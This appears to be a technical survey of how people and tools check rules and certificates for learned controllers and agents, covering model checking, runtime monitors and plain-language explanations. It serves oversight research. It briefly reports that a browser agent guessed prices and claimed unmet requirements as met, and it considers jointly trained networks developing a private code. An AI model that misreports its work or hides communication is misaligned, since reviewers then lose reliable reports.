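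One group only read the rule. The other two had to build robot runs that obeyed it. They needed three winning runs before they could answer "valid" and one losing run before they could answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a runtime monitor checked every run and rejected those that broke the rule.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only read the rule | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
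| Built runs without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Built runs with a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

(The accuracy and time figures leave out the people who gave up, and four others who talked through their reasoning aloud were not part of the comparison.)

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences between the groups were not significant. With about 15 people in each group, a real gain of five points could easily go undetected, so building runs may help a little. But it took nearly twice as long, and 67% accuracy would still be too low for approving most real systems.

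The rise from 45% to 65% does not show progress between the two experiments, because guessing would score 33% in the first, which offered three answers, and 50% in the second, which offered two. Participants beat guessing by about 12 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. The experiments also used different games and rules.

The runs that people built help to explain why the exercise did so little. Without the monitor, 34% of the runs broke the rule, although the instructions asked only for runs that obeyed it. Some were off by one step and others ignored whole clauses. The monitor prevented such mistakes by rejecting 108 of the 506 runs submitted to it, but it could not show people which runs to try. People who built proper runs were more likely to judge a valid rule correctly, but when a rule was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that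 obeyed it. This makes sense, because a person can build three winning runs that obey the rule, conclude that the rule is safe and never come across the losing one.

One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the red robots to catch it, and then check whether the rule would stop it. A model checker does roughly the same thing automatically when it looks for a counterexample. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such edge cases, and wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants might be better at it than experts in logic.

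In the second experiment, however, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so the size of the approval bias may depend on the task. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, as it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group.

### Locating a fault and judging a rule

The Bosch engineers knew there was a fault, had a run that showed it, and only had to work out where it came from. Nobody asked them whether the rules were any good. The people in the capture-the-flag experiment had to judge the rule itself, with no run to look at and no assurance that there was anything to find. Success at the engineers' task is therefore weak evidence that people can do the approver's task.

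In the tank example, a well-marked counterexample to "never above 3" might help every reader find the controller's delay without showing them whether a level of 4 is harmful. If someone carelessly writes the rule as "never above 4", the model checker finds no counterexample, so an approver who relies on counterexamples has nothing to look at, even if the tank overflows at 4.

In the game used by Hurley and colleagues, a program could help people judge a rule by searching for a run that obeys the rule and loses. A single such run would show that the rule does not guarantee a win. But this works only because "winning" has an exact definition, and a program that has the definition can judge the rule without a person. The researchers chose a precise goal so that they could mark the answers, and they acknowledge that real intentions, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", are much harder to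 write down.

A program can't search for runs that violate intentions like that, but it can search for runs that only just obey the written rule. Hurley and colleagues propose using STL's robustness values to find a varied set of such runs and show them to a person. This seems promising because, for the tank rule "at most 4", the run with the lowest robustness reaches 4, and the approver needs to see that run. She can then decide whether that level is safe, which she can judge much better than the program can. But Hurley and colleagues left the idea to future work, and there seems to be no published experiment that gives overseers machine-found counterexamples or borderline runs and measures whether they judge rules better.

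Experience with model finders suggests that examples alone may help less than hoped. A model finder generates examples that satisfy a set of logical constraints, so that the person writing the constraints can see what they allow. Alloy, a modelling language with such a tool, displays its examples as pictures. In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) examined more than 97,000 Alloy models by novices and report that correct models are difficult to write even with these pictures.

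Sullivan (2023), in *Live Programming for Finite Model Finders*, points to a user study in which people preferred to go through a broad set of examples, although researchers used to think that model finders produced too many. She believes the problem is that the examples are too far removed from the constraints behind them, and proposes an editor in which people write constraints and explore examples at the same time. If she is right, approvers would need to see the borderline runs, which clause of the rule allows each run, and what happens to the run when they change that clause.

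### Reviewing what an agent did

The closest recent experiments on learned agents are three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which used neither temporal logic nor model checkers. In each study, twelve employees of a large technology company checked the work of Magentic-UI, a language-model agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and records its steps in text and screenshots.

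The first study used the ordinary record. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent did not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The information was available, but the record was long and repetitive.

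The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. This resembles approving a bad rule after imagining one good plan, because in both cases people accept a plausible story instead of looking for a flaw.

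The third study compared the ordinary interface with a new one that built the requirements and assumptions into the full record, with links between them. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference. Going by the reported averages, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from judging correct answers. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The sample was small, so the true increase in confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

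The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers placed these marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A runtime monitor that checked the agent's actions independently would give more reliable ticks, at least for requirements that can be stated precisely.

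Better ticks would not fix another weakness. Participants often checked the parts where an error would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. They also wanted to know what the agent had failed to look for. One doubted that the agent had searched thoroughly, but said a reviewer could only check whether particular facts were right. A reviewer with a perfect monitor would have much the same problem, because a list of satisfied requirements doesn't show her which requirement is missing.

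## Can the artefacts be put into plain language faithfully?

Siu and colleagues found that people were no better at judging rules written in English than in symbols, but many readers can only use English. A compliance officer who has to approve a certified payment process won't read an inductive invariant. The text she gets should at least be faithful to the artefact. Whoever produces the text can write templates for a program to fill in, ask a general language model to write it, or train a small model to write it and check the output automatically.

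### Filling in a template

Moreira and Campos (2024), in *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, match the form of a broken rule to a library of half-written sentences. Their example is a washing machine that must always either have error code 0 or be in its error state. The model checker finds this counterexample:

| State | Load | Machine | Error code | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
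| 31.1 | empty | starting | 0 | none |
| 31.2 | overloaded | error state | 4 | excessive load detected |
| 31.3 | loaded | beginning door check | 4 | sufficient load removed |

The rule has the form "always (x = a or y = b)", which matches an entry in the library. The tool fills in hand-written descriptions of the two conditions and looks up the two values in the last state. It then outputs an explanation that the error code should be 0 or the machine should be in its error state, but in state 31.3 the code is 4 and the machine is beginning its door check.

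The text is accurate but omits the most useful part of the trace, in which somebody removes the excess laundry and the machine carries on without clearing the error code. An engineer who sees the three states can guess that a reset is missing, but the text alone shows only that the two values are inconsistent. The template language can refer to any part of a run, so a better template could mention the laundry, but its author would have to foresee that this matters.

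Templates also depend on accurate hand-written phrases. Another entry that fits the same rule would have described the last state as one where the code is not 0 but the machine is in its error state. That description is false of state 31.3, and a machine that fit it would be obeying the rule. The tool never showed this phrase because it used the first matching entry. If no entry matches, the user gets no explanation. Moreira and Campos left user studies to future work.

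An earlier system for robots has a similar weakness. *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) defines an explanation as sound if every sentence matches what the robot does somewhere in the counterexample, and looks for the fewest sentences that cover the whole counterexample. The sample explanation has four sentences, such as "The robot moves south when in charging station." A reader could follow the robot's route from these sentences without learning which rule it broke.

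### Asking a language model

A general language model needs no library, and engineers already use one in this way. *UPPAAi* (2026) describes seven case studies with Claude connected to the UPPAAL model checker. In one, the task was to explain a protocol to a newcomer to model checking. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) used language models to put each step of a machine-checked proof into words and then summarise the result.

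In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) measured how faithful plain-language explanations of counterexamples are. They wrote down the correct answers themselves, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain eight counterexamples from four hardware designs. An explanation counted as faithful if it gave the right failing cycle, signals and kind of fault, and made no unsupported claims about signals.

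With a plain prompt, only three of the eight explanations were faithful. The model named the right signals every time and never invented one, but it gave the wrong cycle in four cases and the wrong kind of fault in three. In longer traces, it sometimes reported the cycle where the signals first went wrong instead of the later cycle where the rule failed.

In the tank example, the same mistake might produce the sentence "The tank broke the rule at step 3, when the water reached the limit with the pump still on." This is wrong because the rule was "never above 3" and the level at step 3 was exactly 3. A reader could spot the error with the five-line trace, but not from the sentence alone, which sounds well informed and mentions the right variables.

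Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried a better prompt, which included the failing step and clearer definitions of the kinds of fault. It produced faithful explanations in all six cases where they used it alone, while the other two needed case-specific hints. Eight cases are very few, and part of the improvement came from giving the model the failing step, which it had previously got wrong. Supplying that step still seems sensible, since the verification tool already identifies when the rule failed.

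Finding a cause is harder than copying a cycle number. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) reports a test of whether two language models could identify the causes of a robot's decisions. The robot was controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions. The prompt contained all the information needed, but even the larger model often missed the cause, particularly when cause and effect were separated in time. Newer models may well do better.

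### Rebuilding the certificate from the text

Krishnamurthy and colleagues had to work out the right answers by hand, which nobody can do for thousands of certificates. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, propose an automatic test. They treat an explanation as faithful if somebody could rebuild the certificate from the explanation alone. Their system works in three steps:

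1. A small neural network turns the certificate C into a text. It can copy the names of states directly from the certificate, which avoids most spelling mistakes and inventions.
2. A second network, which sees only the text, rebuilds a certificate C′.
3. An ordinary program extracts the set of facts F from each certificate and compares them. A fact is a state together with its role, such as "second state of the loop".

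The program computes two scores:

Soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

Completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Soundness is the share of the rebuilt facts that were in the original, and completeness is the share of the original facts that survived.

Suppose a text describing the tank's seven-state certificate lists six of the states correctly but leaves out "level 4, pump off". The rebuilt certificate has six facts, all correct, so soundness is 6/6 and completeness is 6/7. If the text instead lists seven states but gives that one as "level 5, pump off", both scores are 6/7.

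Rodriguez and colleagues require perfect soundness, so the first text passes and the second fails. But the first text omits the highest level the water reaches. The six remaining states aren't a valid proof either, because the tank moves from "level 3, pump on" to the missing state. Rodriguez and colleagues recognise that leaving states out of an invariant can invalidate the proof, but they treat completeness as an editorial choice that the network should learn from examples.

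### Results on 420 certificates

The test certificates came from financial compliance processes with 207 named states, such as "SanctionsScreening". They covered six kinds, each with a "yes" and a "no" version, with 35 certificates in each of the twelve categories. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 378 of the 420 texts (90.0%) were sound.

For comparison, four general models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) served as writer and rebuilder in all 16 combinations. The best combination, Opus 4.5 as both writer and rebuilder, scored 76.1%. The general models misspelt state names, left some out of long lists and put others in the wrong role. Some of these failures were harmless, because even a misspelling that no human reader would notice counts as a wrong fact.

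The comparison also favours the small network because its system could choose among 37 settings, while the general models had no such search. The network reached 90.0% with this choice, but only 61.7% with its best single setting, well below Opus 4.5. For some categories, the system used one setting that had worked well on other data. For the rest, it wrote a text with every setting and kept the text whose rebuilt certificate covered the most of the original. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that 37 attempts take their network about 0.2 seconds, while a general model would need about six minutes.

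The worst categories were failed k-induction proofs and "no path exists" certificates, where 26 of 35 texts were sound in each. K-induction is a version of the induction check that assumes the rule has held for k steps in a row. A failed proof contains three groups of states that are easy to mix up. Rodriguez and colleagues give the same reason for the errors in the "no path exists" category, which is puzzling because their own example of such a certificate contains a single state. Across all categories, most of the failed texts had only one wrong fact, usually a real state in the wrong role.

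These mistakes would be hard to notice from the writing. Sound texts scored 0.95 and unsound ones 0.88 on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference texts, where 1 is the maximum.

It isn't clear that the network is better than templates. Rodriguez and colleagues trained it on texts from 48 hand-written templates, and when the second network read template texts, 96.4% passed the round trip. A program that filled in the templates would probably have scored higher than the network on this test. They object to templates because somebody has to write new ones for every new kind of certificate or domain, but their network also needs retraining for a new domain. When they trained the network without one of the four templates in each category and tested it on the missing ones, soundness fell to 82.4%.

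### What the round trip misses

Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound, because the second network sometimes fails to rebuild a certificate from a good text. But the network could also produce the right certificate from an ambiguous text by chance, and choosing among 37 texts by how well it rebuilds certificates from them would favour texts that succeeded by chance. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which translates prose into logic and back, treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions that a successful round trip isn't always reliable evidence of a correct translation.

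The writer and the rebuilder were trained together, so they might also have developed a private code. To test for this, Rodriguez and colleagues shuffled the words in the texts, and soundness fell from 61.7% to 6.2%. Swapping two state names reduced it to 17.1%. The rebuilder therefore depends on the words and their order, but shuffling would also destroy a code hidden in the phrasing. A stronger test would use a rebuilder that had never trained with the writer. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) takes a related precaution when checking formal rules, by having a model translate each rule into English without seeing the original requirement.

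Even a perfect round trip doesn't show that a person will interpret the text as the second network does. In the sample texts for invariants, "YES" means that the rule holds, but in those for bounded searches, which examine runs up to a fixed length, it means that the search found a violation. Both kinds of text match their certificates, but an officer who reads several could easily mistake a violation for an approval.

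The sample texts also refer to the rule only as "the property". An officer would learn that eight named states form a closed set that excludes all unsafe states, but not what counts as unsafe. The program can't penalise this omission because it compares states and their roles and does not extract the rule. The Bosch engineers in Kaleeswaran and colleagues' study found the highlighted part of the specification, the component names and the erroneous state most helpful, so at least for counterexamples, readers want to see the rule.

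Nobody has formally tested these texts on readers. The people responsible for the compliance processes told Rodriguez and colleagues that the texts were understandable and suitable for reports. Their feedback justifies a proper study, but it doesn't show that officers draw the right conclusions from the texts.

### Testing the explainer with a model checker

When a language model explains a learned agent's decisions, there is usually no certificate to rebuild. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) instead tests whether the language model gets the facts right that a good explanation would need. For example, "It turned left because going right leads to a dead end" is a bad explanation if going right is safe.

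Gross and Spieker modelled seven small environments as Markov decision processes: a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle, a water-jug puzzle, a delivery task, stock trading, job scheduling and a dam. A probabilistic model checker computed the highest achievable chance of reaching the goal from each state, and the value of each action. The language models then answered questions about particular states in a fixed format, and a program marked the answers. For each type of question, the researchers chose up to 20 cases they expected to be difficult, such as two states with almost equal chances of success.

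Qwen3.5 scored 85% overall, Gemma 4 31B scored 70%, and the very small Gemma 3 1B scored 43%, below the 51% for random answers. The table below gives each model's average error rate across the environments for each type of question. A dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached, and a bottleneck is a state that every successful run must pass through.

| Question | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B |
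|---|---|---|---|
| Does this group contain a dead end? | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Which action is best? | 21% | 24% | 49% |
| How likely is success from here? | 19% | 26% | 32% |
| Which of two states is safer? | 19% | 65% | 79% |
| Which action is worst? | 12% | 31% | 62% |
| Which of two states is more promising? | 12% | 14% | 65% |
| Does this group contain a bottleneck? | 8% | 38% | 53% |
| How do all the actions rank? | 5% | 22% | 54% |
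| Is this state a bottleneck? | 0% | 11% | 78% |
| Which of two states is the bottleneck? | 0% | 6% | 49% |

Small differences between the rows mean little. The bottleneck questions cover only the slippery grid and the river crossing, both well-known puzzles. The low error for ranking actions probably reflects partial credit, since random answers also did quite well there.

Qwen3.5's average also hides some very weak results. In job scheduling, it picked the best action in only 25% of the difficult cases, slightly less often than random answers did. An operator who had seen it explain the river-crossing puzzle perfectly might trust its explanation of a schedule far too much.

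A model could answer every question correctly and still explain a learned agent badly. The questions are about the best possible behaviour, but an agent may have learned something worse, and its reasons may be unrelated to the facts in the test. Gross and Spieker present correct answers as necessary for faithful explanations. They add that the same method could cover questions about a particular agent if the model checker analysed that agent's behaviour in the environment.

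If a model checker can analyse the environment, it makes sense to give its results to the language model, which then only has to put them into words. Gross and Spieker are more interested in settings where nobody has a formal model to check. They expect their scores to indicate how far to trust explanations in those settings, but their evidence comes only from environments small enough for exact analysis.

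## How large a learned system can be checked?

Exact analysis quickly becomes impractical as systems grow, because the number of states multiplies with every added part. One tank has 12 states, but ten tanks have 12^10, or about 62 billion. Researchers call this state explosion. The number still grows quickly when only reachable states are counted. A single tank reaches only seven of its 12 states, but ten tanks that can start at different times have 7^10 reachable combinations, or about 282 million.

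Agents that learn from images have far more possible inputs. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10^17,000 possible values. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera would produce, but a verifier can't simply skip them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will actually meet. Verifiers commonly check a small region around each training example instead.

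### Fewer states, at a price

Symbolic methods describe sets of states with formulas instead of listing them. The condition "the level is at most 4, and at 4 the pump is off" covers nine states of one tank, and ten copies, one for each tank, cover about 3.5 billion states of ten tanks. Counterexamples from these methods are still ordinary runs of the system. The drawback is in the proofs, because the formula for a less regular system can be enormous.

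Composition means checking the parts separately, so ten tanks have only 120 states to check. This works if the tanks don't affect one another. If they share a water supply, an engineer checking one tank has to assume how the other nine behave, as in the contracts between components at Bosch, and then check that the assumption holds. A counterexample for one tank may depend on behavior that the other nine never show.

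Abstraction merges states that seem alike. Suppose a checker merges levels 0 to 2 into "low" and levels 3 and 4 into "high", and calls level 5 "full". The rule is that the tank never gets full. In the merged model, the tank can go from "high, pump on" to "full", because a tank at level 4 with the pump on would reach level 5. The checker therefore reports a run from low to high to full. The real tank can't do this, because it enters "high" at level 3, and the pump is off by the time it reaches level 4.

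A run that exists only in the abstraction, like this one, is called a spurious counterexample. It depends on the same impossible state, "level 4, pump on", that made the first attempt at an induction proof fail. A tool can detect that the run is spurious by replaying it on the original model, and can then split the band that caused it. With levels 3 and 4 separate, the merged model has five reachable states and the rule holds. Someone who received the run before it was replayed would look for a fault that the controller doesn't have.

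### Checking only what the policy reaches

A model checker normally has to consider every action a controller might take. A trained controller's choices are fixed, so the checker can ignore the other actions. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that works this way. The tool needs a model of the environment as a Markov decision process and a trained policy, the network that chooses the actions.

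1. Start at the initial state and ask the policy for its action.
2. Add every state that could follow that action, with its probability.
3. Do the same for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Give the result to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes figures such as the chance of an accident.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) gives two reasons why checking a model under a fixed policy takes less effort than checking the full model. The model leaves out states that the policy never reaches, and it is easier to check because the policy has already determined every choice of action.

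The savings vary enormously. Gross and colleagues ran these examples on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Environment | States in full model | States under the policy | Time to build and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| Crazy Climber (Atari game) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 3 minutes |
| James Bond (Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 minutes |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 56 minutes |
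| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 70 minutes |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | failed |

(The checks on the two Atari games look only 15 steps ahead.)

In the collision example, an agent has to avoid two obstacles on a grid. Under the policy, the model has exactly 10^6, 11^6 and 12^6 states for the three grid sizes, which is the number of ways to place three objects on each grid. The policy therefore rules out almost no states, but it reduces the number of transitions between them, from 119 million to 29 million on the smallest grid. That was enough for Storm to finish, whereas it ran out of memory on the full model.

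The size of the network hardly matters, because COOL-MC only queries it for actions and never analyses its weights. A much larger network would just make each query slower. *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper about managing stocks of blood platelets, applies the tool to a policy with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. Gross and Spieker also mention earlier work that verified a policy that was a language model.

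Policies that choose actions at random, as language models usually do, take more care to check. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares its method with two alternatives. Following only the policy's most likely action keeps the model small but ignores everything else the policy might do. Checking the whole environment runs out of memory sooner and gives only bounds that don't reflect how the policy performs.

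Once the tool has built the reachable states, an engineer can ask more than whether a rule holds. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, examines a policy for maintaining three bridges on a shared budget. Each bridge has a condition rating from 0 to 9, so there are 1,000 combinations of ratings before one counts the budget or the year, and each extra bridge multiplies them by ten. The policy has a 3.5% chance of breaking the safety rule within 20 years, although the lowest achievable chance is 0%. Gross then uses four kinds of query to investigate the policy:

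- Make one input coarser, such as the rating of one bridge, and compute the risk again.
- Measure how strongly the network's output responds to each input.
- Label each state with the action chosen there, and ask how likely particular patterns of action are.
- Replace one action with another wherever the policy chooses it, and compute the risk again.

These queries reveal, among other things, that the policy pays far more attention to bridge 1 than to the other two. An engineer can act on that, for example by retraining the policy with more cases where bridge 2 or 3 is in poor condition. A single run in which a bridge fails would not have revealed the pattern. (The deterioration rates are invented, so the 3.5% is not a forecast for real bridges.)

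COOL-MC can also use abstraction. For a taxi without an accurate fuel gauge, it can merge fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 and allow any action that the policy would choose at any of them. It then gives best-case and worst-case probabilities instead of a single probability. The worst case may combine choices that the original policy would never make at those fuel levels, so a run that illustrates it can be spurious.

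### Counterexamples as training data

COOL-MC needs a finite set of states. For continuous motion, researchers often use certificates instead, and train one neural network as the controller and another as the certificate. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe the usual procedure, the learner–verifier loop:

1. The learner trains both networks.
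2. The verifier searches for any state at which the certificate breaks one of its conditions.
3. If the verifier finds one, this counterexample joins the training data and the learner tries again.
4. The loop ends when the certificate passes or time runs out.

The earlier system, dx/dt = −x, starts within 1 of zero and is unsafe at a distance of 2 or more. Suppose the learner proposes the certificate x² − 5. Its value at the unsafe state x = 2 is −1, but it should be positive. The verifier returns x = 2, and the learner changes the certificate to, say, x² − 3, which passes.

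That counterexample shows a fault in the certificate. The system itself is safe and never gets near x = 2. An engineer who read a log of such counterexamples would learn where the attempted proofs failed, but could easily mistake the states it lists for dangerous behaviour. Some counterexamples may not even show a fault in the certificate. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, point out that solvers such as dReal, which allow a small numerical error, may return spurious counterexamples, which lead to extra rounds of training.

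The verifier's search usually limits how large a system can be checked. The simplest verifier checks a grid of points so fine that little can change between neighbours. If 100 points per dimension are enough, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. More advanced verifiers avoid the grid but still become harder to run as dimensions are added. Henzinger and colleagues ran one of them, SEEV, on certificates for one satellite approaching another, a problem with three dimensions for position and three for velocity.

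| Certificate network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | valid | 50 seconds |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | valid | 253 seconds |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no answer | over 2 hours |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | invalid | 6 seconds |

The largest network was the quickest because one bad state was enough to reject it.

### Four attempts to go further

Bound propagation makes it possible to verify larger certificate networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) computes simple upper and lower bounds on the quantities in the certificate's conditions over a small region. If the pessimistic bounds meet the conditions, the region passes. If even the optimistic bounds violate them at some point, that point is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the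 program splits the region in two and checks each half.

On one network with two layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 seconds, compared with more than ten minutes for dReal, but another network of the same size required three million regions and 36 minutes. An engineer can also use the splitting to see where the certificate only just meets its conditions, because the regions are smallest there.

Kong and colleagues remove the separate verifier. They divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation in each cell, and train the certificate to reduce the total to zero. If the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. They apply this to systems with random disturbances and prove at least a 95% chance of reaching a goal without an accident. On their main benchmark, the method took 11 minutes in three dimensions, 71 minutes in four and 32 hours in five. If training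 stops before the total reaches zero, an engineer can see which cells have bounds too loose to show whether the certificate holds, but has no counterexample to study.

For ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues use random samples instead of cells. With a million samples, they can be almost certain that the conditions hold everywhere except in a region with a probability of at most 0.013% under the sampling distribution. The promised success rate applies only if the conditions hold in that region too. Nobody knows where the region is, and even a tiny region could lie on a route that the system often takes.

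*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles systems with thousands of dimensions by considering only monotone systems. In a monotone system, having more of something now never leads to less of anything later. In one of the paper's examples, a motorway that never becomes congested after starting with the heaviest permitted traffic on every stretch also never becomes congested after a lighter start. The method divides the possible states into boxes and needs to check only the extreme corners of each box.

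On a population model with two dimensions, a counterexample-guided method took 48 seconds and the new method took 5 seconds. The counterexample-guided method didn't finish within 12 hours on three dimensions, while the new method handled 100 dimensions in 10 seconds. The new method also gives a reason people can understand and repeat, which is that the heaviest start is the worst case.

However, this works only if the system is known to be monotone and the unsafe states are those with too much of some quantity. Even the tank isn't monotone, because a higher level makes the controller switch the pump off sooner, so more water now can mean less water two steps later. Alavi and colleagues reply that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which may make the restriction less severe.

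Finally, a certificate might come from the value function that reinforcement learning already computes. This function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to a charging station, and the reward is 1 at the station and 0 elsewhere. Away from the station, the value rises on average with each step because the next reward gets closer. A constant minus the value therefore falls on average, which is the main condition for a supermartingale certificate.

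Abate, Contro and colleagues prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that this works for every rule in LTL, given suitable rewards and a policy that meets certain conditions, including obeying the rule with probability 1. Their proof covers continuous states, but they tested the method only on a 20 × 20 grid, where they could calculate the values exactly. For all eight rules they tried, the certificate was valid for a policy that obeyed the rule and invalid for one that didn't. On larger problems, a neural network would only estimate the values, and even a small error might make the certificate invalid, so it would still need checking.

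| Method | Largest reported success | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues, bound propagation | certificate with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons | 2.4 minutes | some cases need millions of regions |
| Kong and colleagues, cells | 5 dimensions | 32 hours | number of cells |
| Kong and colleagues, samples | 10 dimensions | 1.6 minutes | conditions may fail in a small unknown region |
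| Alavi and colleagues, monotonicity | 13,659 dimensions | 13 minutes | monotone systems only |
| Abate and colleagues, value functions | grid of 400 cells | not reported | exact values needed |

The number of dimensions alone is a poor measure of difficulty. A power-grid model with 13,659 dimensions was easier to check than a random process with five, because the researchers knew something about the grid model's structure that let them skip nearly all the work. Neural controllers for physical systems may often have such structure, especially if engineers design for it.

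### Checking while the system runs

A proof for the whole state space covers many states the system will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation, and only near the system's current state. In their satellite example, a monitor computes ten times a second every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time, given the limits of its thrusters. If none of these states is unsafe, the satellite can continue. Otherwise the monitor verifies the nearby part of the certificate's boundary, and it can hand control to a backup system if the certificate fails there. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller. The check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when it covered the next 20 seconds.

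Henzinger and colleagues also tried this on the 16-layer certificate, which SEEV had found to be invalid. The monitor detected a problem in five of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An invalid certificate can evidently be good enough for many short stretches of operation.

The guarantee is much weaker than a full proof, because the monitor covers only the next few seconds of a single run. An approver can examine the monitor and the backup system in advance, but she can't know whether the certificate will hold throughout the mission. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the satellite is close to leaving the certified region, the backup may not react in time.

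Random disturbances make checking during operation harder, because a supermartingale certificate only has to fall on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves towards a target but slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which rises with each slip, but even three slips in a row don't show that anything is wrong.

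Their monitor makes imaginary bets against the certificate. Suppose it starts with 1 unit of money and always bets half of what it has. Each slip multiplies its money by 1.375, and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the bet is fair, and the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long the robot runs. The monitor therefore raises an alarm at 20 units. If a steep slope makes the robot slip half the time, the alarm typically comes after about 32 steps.

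The 5% limit applies to false alarms, and many real violations still go undetected. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 5%, which made the certificate's condition fail at every step, yet each of the three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened the controller by 20%, every version raised an alarm in all 50. In a heating system that lost 12% of its heat, the best version detected the violation in every run, after a median of 732 observations, while the other two never detected it. Detection is guaranteed if a violation lasts long enough, but halving the size of the violation roughly quadruples the number of observations required.

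Operators could easily misread this monitor. An alarm is evidence that the original proof no longer applies to the system, which may still be far from an accident. If there is no alarm, the proof may still apply, or the violation may be too small to detect yet.

### The distance to a language model

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared programs that verify neural networks. Its oldest benchmark uses the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. The competition has also used VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the properties to be verified concern only changes to particular photographs, not every possible input. The largest certificate network that Vertovec and colleagues verified has about 66,000 weights between its hidden layers. The largest downloadable language models have around a trillion weights or more.

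Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would have to state the rule to be checked. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers could write rules like "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, don't report that there is no conflict" and translate them into ranges of numbers. A language model's input is text, and nobody knows how to describe all harmful requests as ranges of numbers.

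The formats can also make simple rules unreadable. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a rule that small changes to an image should not alter its classification. It takes one line in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language. An approver could hardly check that version by reading it. Newer languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let people write a short rule that a program then translates.

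Methods that treat the network as a black box avoid the problem of its size. COOL-MC could in principle check a language model that plays a small game, but it needs a finite model of everything the agent might encounter, and nobody has one for the web or a company's computers. A runtime monitor needs only the rule it checks and a reliable record of what the agent does.

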